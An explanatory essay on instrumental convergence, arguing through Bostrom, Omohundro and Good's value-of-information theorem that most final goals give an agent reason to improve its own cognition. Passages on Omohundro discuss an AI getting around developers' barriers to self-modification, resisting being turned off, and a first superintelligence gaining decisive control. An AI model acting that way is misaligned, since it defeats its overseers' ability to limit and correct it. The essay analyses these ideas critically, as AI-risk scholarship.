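# Why almost any final goal rewards an agent for improving its own cognition

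## Final goals, means and what counts as better cognition

Instrumental convergence is the idea, in decision theory and AI safety research, that agents with very different goals will often have reason to seek the same means. An agent here is anything that has goals and beliefs and acts in the way it believes will best serve those goals, such as a person, a firm or a sufficiently capable AI system. Money, for example, helps both a stamp collector and someone who wants to found a hospital. Better cognition may be useful for a wider range of goals than money is. An agent that predicts more accurately and plans further ahead will usually be more likely to achieve its goals, whatever they are, so a great many goals seem to give an agent a reason to improve its own cognition.

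The question matters for AI risk because companies have begun to pursue recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better system that builds a better one still. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes this as an abstract, futuristic idea until recently. If nearly every final goal gives a capable system a reason to take part in that process, developers cannot prevent it simply by choosing a modest goal. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that a fast version of the process could cause humans to lose control of such systems, though they stress that this is very uncertain.

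### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve something else. A student who wants a medical degree in order to practise, and wants to practise in order to relieve suffering, has one final goal and two instrumental ones. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. An office worker wants paperclips to hold pages together, while an AI system could in principle want them for themselves. Similarly, a mathematician may value understanding a proof even if nothing ever follows from it, and so already has a reason to want a better mind. The argument about self-improvement is meant for agents that don't value intelligence for its own sake.

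The stock examples of final goals come from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), in which Bostrom imagines an AI whose sole fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, to calculate decimal places of pi indefinitely, or to maximise the number of paperclips in its future lightcone, the region of space and time that its actions could ever affect. (The paperclip example goes back to a 2003 paper by Bostrom.) These goals are bizarre by human standards, but Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

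If the orthogonality thesis is right, an observer cannot infer an agent's final goals from its intelligence. The observer may still be able to predict some of the agent's instrumental goals, because some of the same means help with both counting sand and computing pi.

### Expected utility

Agents seldom know in advance which action will work. Decision theorists deal with this through expected utility, which is the value of an action's possible outcomes to the agent, averaged by their probabilities. For an action A,

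EU(A) = Σ p(o) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes, p(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does A, and U(o) is its utility, a number for how strongly the agent prefers it. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the action with the highest total.

Two agents with the same beliefs and the same ranking of outcomes can be right to make different choices, including about upgrades to their own cognition, because how much they value each outcome also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella is a nuisance but guarantees staying dry, which is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella.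 Now suppose that getting wet is worth 2, staying dry with the umbrella 4, and staying dry without it 8. The ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it at home.

Value here always means value "according to the agent in question" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Decision Theory*, 2015). It need not be selfish, or consist of pleasure or money. The sand-counter's utility might be the number of grains it has counted correctly. For this reason, Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats expected utility maximisation as an assumption about how an agent chooses means, which leaves its final goals entirely open. He also calls the assumption substantive and is sceptical of arguments that any sufficiently optimised agent must satisfy it. The theory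 sets a standard for choosing well, and a person or machine may fall short of it.

### Intelligence as skill with means

Bostrom defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which does not include wisdom about what is worth wanting. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a hedonist who cares about future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. This man would rather suffer agony on a future Tuesday than a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the hedonist could still be superb at arranging for all his pains to fall on Tuesdays, and that skill is what helps an observer predict what he will do.

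*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) gives Legg and Hutter's rival definition, which looks almost the same: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Using it here would settle the matter too quickly, because more intelligence would then help with goals by definition, at least on average. On Bostrom's definition, an agent can become a better planner and gain nothing by it, because its task was already easy or because luck decides the result. Whether better cognition helps then depends on the agent's situation.

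### Four kinds of cognitive enhancement

Cognitive enhancement is any lasting improvement in an agent's algorithms, hardware, knowledge or reasoning. This excludes one-off efforts, such as thinking for another hour about today's problem, and tools that only increase physical output, such as a faster wire-bending machine that makes more paperclips without improving anyone's decisions. Bostrom uses the term more narrowly, discussing efficient algorithms mainly as technology and extra computing power as a resource. But all of these can improve an agent's decisions, which is a good reason to treat them together.

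Computer chess illustrates the four kinds well, since a chess program has one plain goal and people measure playing strength closely. The program looks ahead through possible moves and replies and scores the resulting positions. A better algorithm lets it choose the same move with less computation, for instance by skipping branches that cannot affect its choice. More hardware lets the same program examine more positions in the time it has. Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, could calculate 200 million positions per second, and according to the chess case study in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), old programs also play much better on modern machines. Opening books and endgame databases add knowledge, so the program doesn't have to work out during a game what others have already worked out. The paper *Comparing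 Typical Opening Move Choices Made by Humans and Chess Engines* lists such databases among the advances behind grandmaster-strength programs, alongside better search, evaluation and hardware.

Better reasoning means drawing better conclusions from the same evidence, which in chess is the position on the board. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, used to score positions with a formula that experts wrote by hand. In 2020 its developers added a neural network trained on the evaluations of millions of positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of more than 80 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating of playing strength. By the usual Elo formula, an 80-point gain raises a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 61%, counting a draw as half a win.

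Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new version of Stockfish, which used a neural network, looked at about half as many positions per second as the old one. The developers had given up search speed for better judgement, and the program played much better overall. Both speed and judgement can improve over time. According to its 2026 release note, Stockfish 18 gains up to 46 Elo points over the previous version and can search over 500 million positions per second on the best hardware. But at any given moment, one kind of improvement may use up resources that another kind needs.

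An AI system in charge of a paperclip factory would have the same options, though its measurements would be messier. A better scheduling algorithm might assign the week's orders to machines in an hour instead of overnight. With more servers, the old algorithm could compare thousands of floor layouts instead of dozens. The system might learn something new, such as that a cheaper supplier's wire snaps in cold weather. Or it might reason better about the maintenance records it already has, and work out that jams follow shift changes and have little to do with the age of the machines.

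The kinds of enhancement overlap. Stockfish's network is software, like a search algorithm, but it also contains knowledge from the positions it was trained on. Chan and colleagues divide advances in AI into just hardware and software, counting data, algorithms, code and research processes as software. They do this because developers can put an improved system back to work on research almost at once, while better hardware typically requires years of manufacturing and construction. Delay makes an enhancement less valuable, so its kind affects whether an agent should pursue it.

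### When an enhancement pays

The basic test is short. An enhancement pays when the rise in the chance of success, times the value of success, exceeds the cost:

(p₁ − p₀) × V > C

Here p₀ is the agent's chance of success without the enhancement, p₁ its chance with it, V the value of success (with failure worth nothing) and C the cost of the enhancement. Suppose that success is worth 100 and an enhancement would raise the chance of it from 40% to 60%. The enhancement is then worth 0.2 × 100 = 20, so it is worthwhile at a cost of 5 but not at a cost of 25. The agent's expected utility is 40 without the enhancement, 60 − 5 = 55 with it at the lower cost, and 60 − 25 = 35 with it at the higher cost.

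How much the goal is worth matters as much as the size of the improvement. If the goal is worth only 10, the same rise from 40% to 60% is worth 2, and even the upgrade that uses fewer resources is not worthwhile.

The cost of an enhancement has to be measured in the same units as the value of success. Bostrom mentions the time and effort that go into acquiring knowledge or intelligence, and the extra storage and processing they may demand. A human student minds the effort and the fees, but to an agent whose only final goal is to compute digits of pi, effort and money matter only as means. For such an agent, the cost of an enhancement is whatever the same resources would otherwise have done for the goal. Say the factory's AI can spend its budget either on servers, which would raise its chance of meeting the year's target by 20 percentage points, or on a reserve of wire, which would raise it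 by 25. If meeting the target is worth 100, the servers add 20 in expected value but cost the 25 that the wire would have added. Buying them is therefore a mistake, even though they would make the system smarter and more likely to succeed than it is now.

This simple version treats the goal as all or nothing. When success comes in degrees, as it does for an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, the left side of the test becomes the agent's expected utility with the enhancement minus its expected utility without it. The simple version also assumes p₁ is known. In practice, the agent has to estimate p₁ by judging how well it will do with abilities it does not yet have, which can be hard.

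### Useful to have, and likely to be chosen

Bostrom's definition of a convergent instrumental goal says that some means would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these two claims. He calls the claim about usefulness Goal Realization and the claim about behaviour Goal Pursuit, and he thinks the second is much harder to establish. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, the factory's AI might leave a rival's stolen files alone, even if it could learn a great deal from them, because it also gives weight to the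 law.

Thorstad's example depends on the agent having other values, and a pure pi-calculator has none. Such an agent may still pass up a useful upgrade because it has a better alternative. In the earlier example, the agent has a 40% chance at a goal worth 100 and can raise it to 60% by upgrading itself at a cost of 5. Suppose it can instead consult an expert, which raises the chance to 58% at a cost of 1. The upgrade passes the basic test of usefulness, with a net gain of 15, but the expert brings a net gain of 17, so an agent that maximises expected utility hires the expert and stays as it is. Comparing the agent with and without an enhancement is enough to show that the enhancement is useful, but showing that the agent would choose it requires a comparison with everything else the agent could do.

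The agent must also notice the reason and act on it. Many people know that a language course would benefit them but never sign up. Bostrom expects this to matter less as intelligence grows, because more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise their instrumental reasons. It is plausible that they would recognise them, but they might still not act on them. Thorstad points out that many arguments of this kind assume that artificial agents are well modelled as having goals and optimising for them, which may not be obvious.

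An agent can also value a means without pursuing it to the extreme. Thorstad observes that most people pursue some money, but few would rob a bank for it and fewer still want to rule the world. Similarly, an agent might readily read the manual for a machine it has to run but have no interest in using every computer it can reach to make itself smarter.

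## The argument as Omohundro and Bostrom stated it

In 1965 the British mathematician Irving John Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, in which he imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His argument concerns what the machine could do and leaves open whether it would want to design a successor or would do so only if its owners asked.

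Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company was working on self-improving AI, took up the question of motive in 2007, and Bostrom gave his own version in 2012. Their shared argument has six steps:

1. An agent chooses the actions that it expects to serve its final goal best.
2. Better cognition leads to better decisions, which make the agent more likely to achieve its final goal. This holds for a wide range of final goals and situations.
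3. So cognitive enhancement would be useful to a wide range of agents.
4. Many of these agents can find an improvement to their own cognition and carry it out.
5. For many of them, the improvement is worth more than it costs, counting its risks and whatever else the agent could do with the same resources.
6. So many agents with very different final goals will choose to improve their own cognition.

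Even if the argument is sound up to the claim about usefulness in step 3, it could fail to establish the claim about choice in step 6. Omohundro says more about why an improvement is so valuable, and Bostrom says more about when it is not.

### Changes that last

Omohundro's case for self-improvement rests on the fact that a change to an agent affects every later task, whereas most of its actions affect only one. In a conference talk in March 2008, which he posted online as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he argued that a system that makes its algorithms more efficient, or learns faster, will perform better forever. He therefore expected such systems to be strongly motivated to improve themselves.

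Suppose the AI in charge of the paperclip factory can rewrite its scheduling program, but doing so loses 1,000 paperclips of output. The new program then adds 10 paperclips a day. Alternatively, the AI can think harder about tomorrow's schedule and gain 50 paperclips once, without losing any output. After one day the rewrite looks like the worse choice, but after a year it has added 3,650 paperclips. If the factory were due to close in a month, the rewrite would add only about 300 and would not be worthwhile. When Omohundro writes "forever", he assumes that the agent has a long time to use what it has gained.

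A mistaken change that subtly altered a system's goals could make it work against its present goals for the rest of its existence. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a malicious suggestion, gives it the goal of burning them. He concludes that a system would deliberate carefully before modifying itself and would first want a detailed model of its own workings. It would also want to make its goals explicit, so that changes made by later versions would serve the same goals.

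Peter Salib, a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to, since the improved system might not share the original's goals and could threaten it.

### What an agent would improve

In his 2007 Singularity Summit talk (*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*), Omohundro gave a rule for choosing among improvements, which he calls the resource balance principle. A body has limited space for its heart and lungs. If a slightly larger heart would help more than slightly larger lungs, the body would do better to give the heart some of the lungs' space. In the best design, a little more of either would help equally. The same rule applies to how a system divides its hardware between memory and processing, and to which memories it keeps. It should store in full a lesson about tigers that may save its life,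 but it can compress a less important memory, merge it with others or forget it.

Omohundro uses the principle to predict what a system will improve, but it also limits how far self-improvement should go. The factory's servers, wire and machines all come out of the same budget. Once a little more money would do as much good spent on wire as on servers, the AI has no reason to shift more of the budget to servers. A badly balanced system may therefore have a strong reason to change itself, but only a weak reason to keep growing once it has fixed the imbalance.

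### Removing irrationality

Omohundro's second argument for self-improvement starts from waste. Anything an agent does, including computation, takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). He uses "vulnerability" to mean anything that consumes an agent's resources with no benefit by the agent's own standards.

Circular preferences are a simple example. Someone might prefer being in San Francisco to being in Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. Each drive looks like an improvement, but after three this person is back in Palo Alto with less time and fuel, and has the same reason to set off again.

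Inconsistent beliefs can also lose an agent money. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain. A bookie offers it a $58 ticket that pays $100 if it rains. By the agent's beliefs the ticket is worth 0.6 × $100 = $60, so the agent buys it. For the same reason, the agent buys a second $58 ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't rain. The agent has spent $116 and will collect exactly $100 whatever the weather, so it is certain to lose $16. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

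The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern began the formal study of such choices in the 1940s. Omohundro restates their results, and later extensions of them, as a theorem that an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as if it maximised expected utility, using probabilities that it updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs from evidence. Omohundro argued in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) that self-improvement would make systems converge on this design.

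Competition removes some irrationality from animals and firms, but only in situations that actually arise. Omohundro remembers a bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month, because natural selection had not prepared it for cars. A system that could examine itself could look for possible weaknesses before a situation exposed them. Omohundro thinks it would have an incentive to remove them all, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

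The theorem describes an agent that has no vulnerabilities. It does not show that an agent with some vulnerabilities will lose much through them, or that the agent will care if it does. An agent that wastes its resources has a reason to stop only if it already wants to save them for its goals, and it will stop only if it acts on that reason. Omohundro's second route therefore works best for an agent that is already fairly rational.

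Bostrom uses the Dutch book to make a similar point. An agent that does not expect to meet a clever bookie, or that refuses to bet, may lose little by having some inconsistent beliefs. It may even gain, because it saves the effort of fixing them or because they send a useful signal to others. Bostrom concludes that there is no general reason to expect agents to pursue cognitive enhancements that are of no use to them. Inconsistent beliefs can still lead an agent that never bets to decide badly, for instance about whether to carry an umbrella, so the harm they do depends on the decisions the agent faces.

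### Bostrom's argument and his exceptions

Bostrom argues that a more rational or intelligent agent tends to make better decisions, and so is more likely to achieve its final goals. He therefore expects many kinds of intelligent agent to adopt cognitive enhancement as an instrumental goal. He expects them to value many kinds of information for much the same reason, though not information that will never affect a decision. His claim is more cautious than Omohundro's. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the paper behind the 2008 talk, Omohundro predicted a drive to self-improvement in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design".

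Besides useless consistency, Bostrom gives several reasons why an agent might not want to be smarter. One is that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for its own intelligence and knowledge. If the factory's AI can always call an excellent maintenance engineer, it gains little by studying maintenance. This exception is limited, because the agent needs enough judgement to tell good advice from bad, and the expert must remain available and honest. Advice can replace an agent's knowledge of a subject more easily than its ability to decide whom to trust.

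An agent may also prefer to know less when knowledge takes too much effort to acquire or too much storage to keep. It may even shed an ability it already has, as a sea squirt larva does when it settles on a rock and digests part of its brain. Bostrom makes a similar point about new technology, including more efficient algorithms, which an agent must learn to use and fit in with what it already has. A better scheduling program may not be worth adopting if the factory must stop for weeks while the AI rebuilds everything that depended on the old one.

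Finally, an agent's goals may include not knowing certain facts, as when someone wants to enjoy a detective novel without knowing the ending. Other agents can also make ignorance or limited ability useful, either by rewarding it or by trusting a commitment more when they know the agent cannot easily find a way out of it. Bostrom thinks all these reasons often apply to people.

### When the reason is strongest

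Bostrom also says that cognitive enhancement could be enormously valuable to an agent that meets two conditions. First, its final goals are fairly unbounded, so it can always, or nearly always, do better by its own standards. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible is like this, and Bostrom thinks that even one that wants only 32 might keep using resources to check its count. Second, the agent is in a position to become the first superintelligence, a mind that reasons far better than any human. It could then gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and shape the future to its preferences, including how resources beyond Earth are used.

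Both conditions can help an enhancement pass the basic test, (p₁ − p₀) × V > C. Unbounded goals can make V, the value of success, very large. The chance to be first can let an enhancement greatly increase the probability of success, from p₀ to p₁, since nobody else is yet powerful enough to stop the agent. Even a small increase may be enough if V is large. If success is worth 1,000,000 and an enhancement raises its probability from 0.1% to 1%, the enhancement is worth 0.009 × 1,000,000 = 9,000.

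Bostrom says that a rational agent would place a very high instrumental value on cognitive enhancement "at least in this special case". The claim doesn't extend to an agent with modest goals or no realistic chance of overtaking its rivals. He also says that nobody yet fully understands how the possible existence of other powerful agents affects convergent instrumental goals. For example, if a rival might attack in response to an upgrade, the agent would have to weigh that risk against the benefits.

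### Drives and barriers

Omohundro defines his drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom admits that "drive" is short and evocative but thinks it misleading because it suggests a psychological pull that a person feels and sometimes resists by willpower. Nearly everyone in a modern society has an instrumental reason to file tax returns, because doing so avoids trouble that would interfere with many of their other goals. But one would not normally say that they have a drive to do it.

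The distinction affects predictions. A person may crave sugar after it has stopped doing any good, but if a government abolished income tax, most people would stop filing returns at once. If self-improvement is more like filing a tax return, an agent will lose interest in it when it no longer helps. Omohundro's view is closer to this than the word "drives" suggests. In 2007 he described the drives as economic pressures, which an agent need not follow if it has an explicit goal that conflicts with them, although going against them puts it at a disadvantage.

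A year later, Omohundro thought that trying to prevent self-improvement was hopeless. Developers might keep a system away from its own code or give it an aversion to changing itself, but he expected an intelligent system to look for a way around either measure if changing itself would serve its goals. He thought developers should instead make sure that self-improving systems behave as people want.

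Omohundro offered no experiments in support, and his conclusion is stronger than his reasoning allows. A barrier can make an upgrade not worth pursuing even if the agent could eventually get past it, because doing so takes resources and may provoke a response from the people who built it. The agent may also have an easier way to reach its goal. Its values matter too. An agent that is averse to one particular act still has a reason to get the same result another way, whereas an agent that wants to stay within the limits its developers intended has less reason to look for one. Omohundro's argument is stronger for a capable agent that has much to gain from an upgrade and doesn't care about staying within those limits.

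### The claim in 2025

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, make the claim more simply. In *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* (2025), a supplement to their book on AI risk, they write that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, since being smarter probably helps with whatever one wants. They accept that the AIs of the time could not remake themselves at will and understood their own weights, the numbers that training adjusts, no better than people understand their own neurons. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to change, perhaps because AIs will learn to edit their weights or will build a successor that is easier to understand.

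They focus mainly on what an AI would count as an improvement. It would fix what it saw as flaws, so developers should not expect it to become kinder as it becomes smarter. Similarly, a serial killer who became more intelligent and disciplined would probably be more dangerous. An AI that began with something like human curiosity might replace it with a more efficient calculation of what each piece of information is worth.

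This short version omits Bostrom's exceptions, so the word "probably" has to cover many cases. The argument is most plausible for an AI that has ambitious goals and can improve itself using few resources.

### An objection about chess programs

Omohundro often illustrates his argument with a chess-playing robot that tries to acquire more resources and resists being turned off. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a 2018 blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, disputes this example. A chess program searches a space of options defined by its makers, which consists of ways to play chess and does not include buying a faster computer. Because the program's goal has meaning only within that space, the post argues, no amount of extra computing power will make the program pursue its goal by other means.

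This is true of ordinary chess programs. Stockfish searches only chess positions, however fast its hardware. Such a program does not satisfy step 4 of the argument, because its search cannot include improvements to itself.

Omohundro can reply that he had a different kind of system in mind. In 2007 he defined a self-improving AI as one that understands its own behaviour and can change itself, and his 2008 argument concerns systems that can model the future effects of their actions. A chess-playing system with those abilities could choose to change itself. Responsible Intelligent Systems accepts that a program with a wider search space could find the strategies Omohundro describes, but regards this reply as begging the question. The post adds that people who teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants should not be surprised when it kills its opponent.

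The reply defends Omohundro's argument by narrowing it. More computing power alone will not make Stockfish want better hardware, so the argument does not apply to every program that people describe as having a goal. It does apply to an agent whose job is to write and run software, if the agent can access its own program, which is also software. Such an agent can consider upgrading itself, though it still has to compare the upgrade with its other options.

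## Why free information cannot lower expected utility

Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom proves that better cognition leads to better decisions, which is step 2 of their argument. Good proved something close to it in 1967, two years after his paper on ultraintelligent machines. He showed that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by collecting free information before it decides.

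In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse should use all the available evidence about the race and not just one fact, such as that the champion jockey will ride. The question was puzzling because some philosophers held that a probability is a logical relation between a statement and the evidence for it. On that view, the probabilities based on one fact and on all the evidence are both correct, each relative to its own evidence. Good replied in a three-page note, "On the Principle of Total Evidence", which Torsell (2024) reconstructs in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Good argued that the bettor should prefer the probability that rests on more evidence because acting on it has at least as high an expected utility.

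### What a test is worth

Suppose the AI in charge of the paperclip factory must buy wire from one of two suppliers. The new supplier's wire is equally likely to be sound or brittle. Buying it (action A) gives a utility of 10 if it is sound and 0 if it is brittle. Buying the usual supplier's wire (action B) gives 6 either way. If the AI learns nothing more, A has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the AI should choose B and get 6.

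Now suppose the AI can first run a free test that is always right. Half the time it will find that the new wire is sound, buy it and get 10. The other half it will buy the usual wire and get 6. Testing first has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. The value of information is the expected utility of deciding with the information minus that of deciding without it, so the test is worth 8 − 6 = 2.

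A less reliable test is worth less. If the test is 80% accurate, a favourable result raises the probability that the wire is sound from 50% to 80%. Action A is then worth 8 and beats B. After an unfavourable result A is worth only 2, so the AI buys the usual wire. The average is 7, so the test is worth 1. If the test is only 60% accurate, a favourable result makes A worth 6, which equals B, so the AI gains nothing by switching.

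| Test | Best choice after a favourable result | Best choice after an unfavourable result | Expected utility | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | B: 6 | B: 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 60% accurate | A or B: 6 | B: 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 80% accurate | A: 8 | B: 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Always right | A: 10 | B: 6 | 8 | 2 |

The AI learns something about the wire from the 60% test, but nothing that would lead to a better choice. An agent that wants information only as a means to its goals gains nothing from information that cannot change what it does, which is why Bostrom makes an exception for information that will never affect a decision. The value of a test also depends on the decision it informs. If the usual wire paid 5.5 instead of 6, the AI would switch after a favourable result from the 60% test, and the test would be worth 0.25.

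### The proof

Good's theorem covers any number of states, actions and test results. Let p(s) be the agent's probability for a state s, p(e | s) the probability of a test result e if s is the true state, and U(a, s) the utility of action a in that state. For each action and each result, define

g(a, e) = Σ p(s) × p(e | s) × U(a, s)

where the sum runs over the states. This is the part of the action's expected utility that comes from cases in which the result is e. Adding up g(a, e) over all the results gives the ordinary expected utility of a, because some result must occur. An agent that decides without the test picks one action for all cases, and gets

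max over a of [Σ g(a, e)]

with the sum running over the results. An agent that runs the test can pick a different action for each result. By Bayes' rule, the best action after seeing e is the one with the highest g(a, e), so this agent gets

Σ [max over a of g(a, e)]

The second quantity is always at least as large as the first. Let b be the best action without the test. For every result, the highest g(a, e) is at least g(b, e), because b is one of the actions the agent can choose. The sum of these highest values over all results is therefore at least what b would have brought without the test.

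For the 80% test in the factory example, the numbers are as follows.

| | Favourable result | Unfavourable result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Action B | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Best action for each result | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Without the test, the AI must choose a whole row, and the best row adds up to 6. With the test, it can choose the best number in each column. It can still buy the usual wire whatever the result and get 3 and 3, so the test cannot leave it with less than 6.

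Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, states that the gain is more than zero exactly when the agent gives some probability to a result after which its original choice would no longer be among the best. He also specifies that the evidence must be true and that exactly one of the possible findings must be correct in any situation.

True evidence can lead an agent to a worse choice. Pettigrew imagines someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying indoors has a utility of 8 in any weather, while going out has a utility of 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out has an expected utility of 7, so this person stays in. If they learn that it is not raining, the expected utility of going out rises to 10 and they go. If it is in fact windy, they get 6 instead of the 8 they would have got by learning nothing. But before they find out whether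 it is raining, the prospect of finding out still raises their expected utility. With probability 1/3 they will learn that it is raining and stay in for 8, and otherwise they will go out for an average of 10, so their expected utility is about 9.3 rather than 8. Good's result concerns this average, so an agent that regrets learning a particular piece of information is not a counterexample.

### Ramsey's curve

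Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher who died in 1930, proved a version of the result before Good did, in two manuscript pages from the 1920s. The note came out sixty years after his death as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990).

Ramsey considered how an agent's expected utility changes with its probability for some unknown fact, if it always makes the best choice for that probability. In the factory example, let p be the probability that the new wire is sound. When p is below 0.6, the AI buys the usual wire and gets 6. Above 0.6, it buys the new wire and expects 10p. On a graph against p, its expected utility is flat up to 0.6 and then rises. The 80% test will move p from 0.5 to either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. The graph's height is 6 at 0.2 and 8 at 0.8, and a straight line between those points has a height of 7 at 0.5, which is the AI's expected utility with the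 test. Without the test it expects 6, so the test is worth 1.

The same picture works for any free evidence. Evidence may raise or lower p, but the possible new values must average to the old one. Because the curve never bends downwards, a straight line joining two points on it never falls below it.

Ramsey's own curve bends upwards everywhere because, as Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge*, his agent adjusts quantities that can vary smoothly, and its best setting depends on the unknown fact. For such an agent, any evidence that changes p has positive value. Suppose the factory's AI can set a dial anywhere from 0 to 1, where 1 is right for sound wire and 0 for brittle wire, and the payoff is 100 × (1 − the square of the error). With p at 0.5, the best setting is 0.5, which has an expected payoff of 75. After a 60% test, the AI sets the dial to 0.6 or 0.4, and the expected payoff rises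 to 76. The same test was useless for choosing between two suppliers. An agent that can fine-tune its actions will find many more kinds of information useful than one with only a few options.

The logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related proof in 1931, which Torsell thinks later writers have neglected. She compared people who bet repeatedly on the same kind of event but have different amounts of information about each case. In Torsell's example, someone bets on coins from a bag in which red coins land heads 80% of the time and blue ones 30%. A bettor who sees each coin's colour can choose the best bet for that colour, and can still make the bet they would have made without looking. Pettigrew credits Hosiasson with a more general result, that a more informative source is never worse than a less informative one. An agent that already has some information therefore cannot lower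 its expected utility by getting a more detailed version for free.

### From new evidence to better thinking

Good's theorem is about collecting new evidence, but much cognitive enhancement consists of using old evidence better. Good partly connected the two. Critics could object that he had not justified taking account of the evidence one already has, which was Ayer's question. He replied that existing evidence is like a written record, and that consulting the record is another observation. The theorem therefore applies to consulting it as well, if doing so takes almost no time or effort.

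Looking something up is easier to treat as an observation than working something out. In the standard theory, an agent that obeys the laws of probability is certain of every logical truth. This perfect Bayesian has already drawn every conclusion its evidence supports, so it gains nothing from thinking. It might want a new sensor, but a better search algorithm or a faster processor would not improve its decisions. The theorem was therefore proved for an agent that does not need most of the enhancements in this argument.

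Pettigrew uses an idea of the philosopher Hacking to extend the theory to bounded agents, which have limited time, memory and computing power. Hacking treats reasoning as a way of ruling out possibilities, including some that are logically impossible but that the agent has not yet excluded. Suppose a student wants to know whether a formula with two variables is true in all four possible cases. Before checking any of them, the student considers all sixteen patterns of true and false across the four cases and gives each a probability of 1/16. Each case that turns out true rules out half of the remaining patterns, so the probability that the formula is always true rises from 1/16 to 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and finally 1.

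On this account, working something out is like running a test. If the factory's AI has records from which it could calculate whether the new wire is sound, but has not yet done so, the calculation is worth 2, as much as a perfect test of the wire.

Skyrms extends Good's theorem to "just thinking", on the condition that the agent's present probability for any claim equals the average of the probabilities it expects to have afterwards. The AI violates this condition if it now gives a 50% probability to the wire being sound but is sure that it will be 80% confident after an upgrade, whatever the records show. It should either be 80% confident already or stop regarding the upgrade as a source of knowledge. Ulysses expected the Sirens' song to convince him that the rocks were safe, and he sensibly did not treat that expectation as a reason to think them safe.

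Good's theorem supports gathering evidence more strongly than it supports thinking. It assumes that the agent always picks the action with the highest expected utility, but a bounded agent may miscalculate and pick the wrong one. A better algorithm may help such an agent a great deal, but the proof does not cover that gain. The agent must also have sensible probabilities for what its thinking will reveal, which is hard when it does not understand the problem well. If it trusts a faulty method of reasoning, thinking may leave it worse off even though it expected to gain.

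A bounded agent can gain from thinking, but thinking also uses time and memory. A perfect Bayesian could think without using either, but it would gain nothing by doing so. Tarsney, who applies the theorem to self-improvement, therefore admits that this takes some idealisation. A bounded agent that reasons better is in much the same position as one that learns more, so the theorem gives good support to the claim that better reasoning tends to be useful, though it does not prove it.

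### Five conditions

An enhancement cannot lower an agent's expected utility if it meets five conditions. The factory example shows what can happen when each one fails.

1. **It costs nothing.** The 80% test is worth 1, so the AI should refuse it at any price above 1. Delay counts as a cost, and so does the risk of never deciding. Skyrms points out that an agent that always accepted one more piece of free information, and could always postpone its choice, would never act. The process as a whole has to be free, including its effect on when the agent decides.

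2. **The old behaviour remains available.** Suppose the usual supplier sells out while the AI is running its test. The AI must then buy the new wire whatever the result, and its expected utility falls from 6 to 5. A test can also destroy what it examines. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who is supposed to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure.

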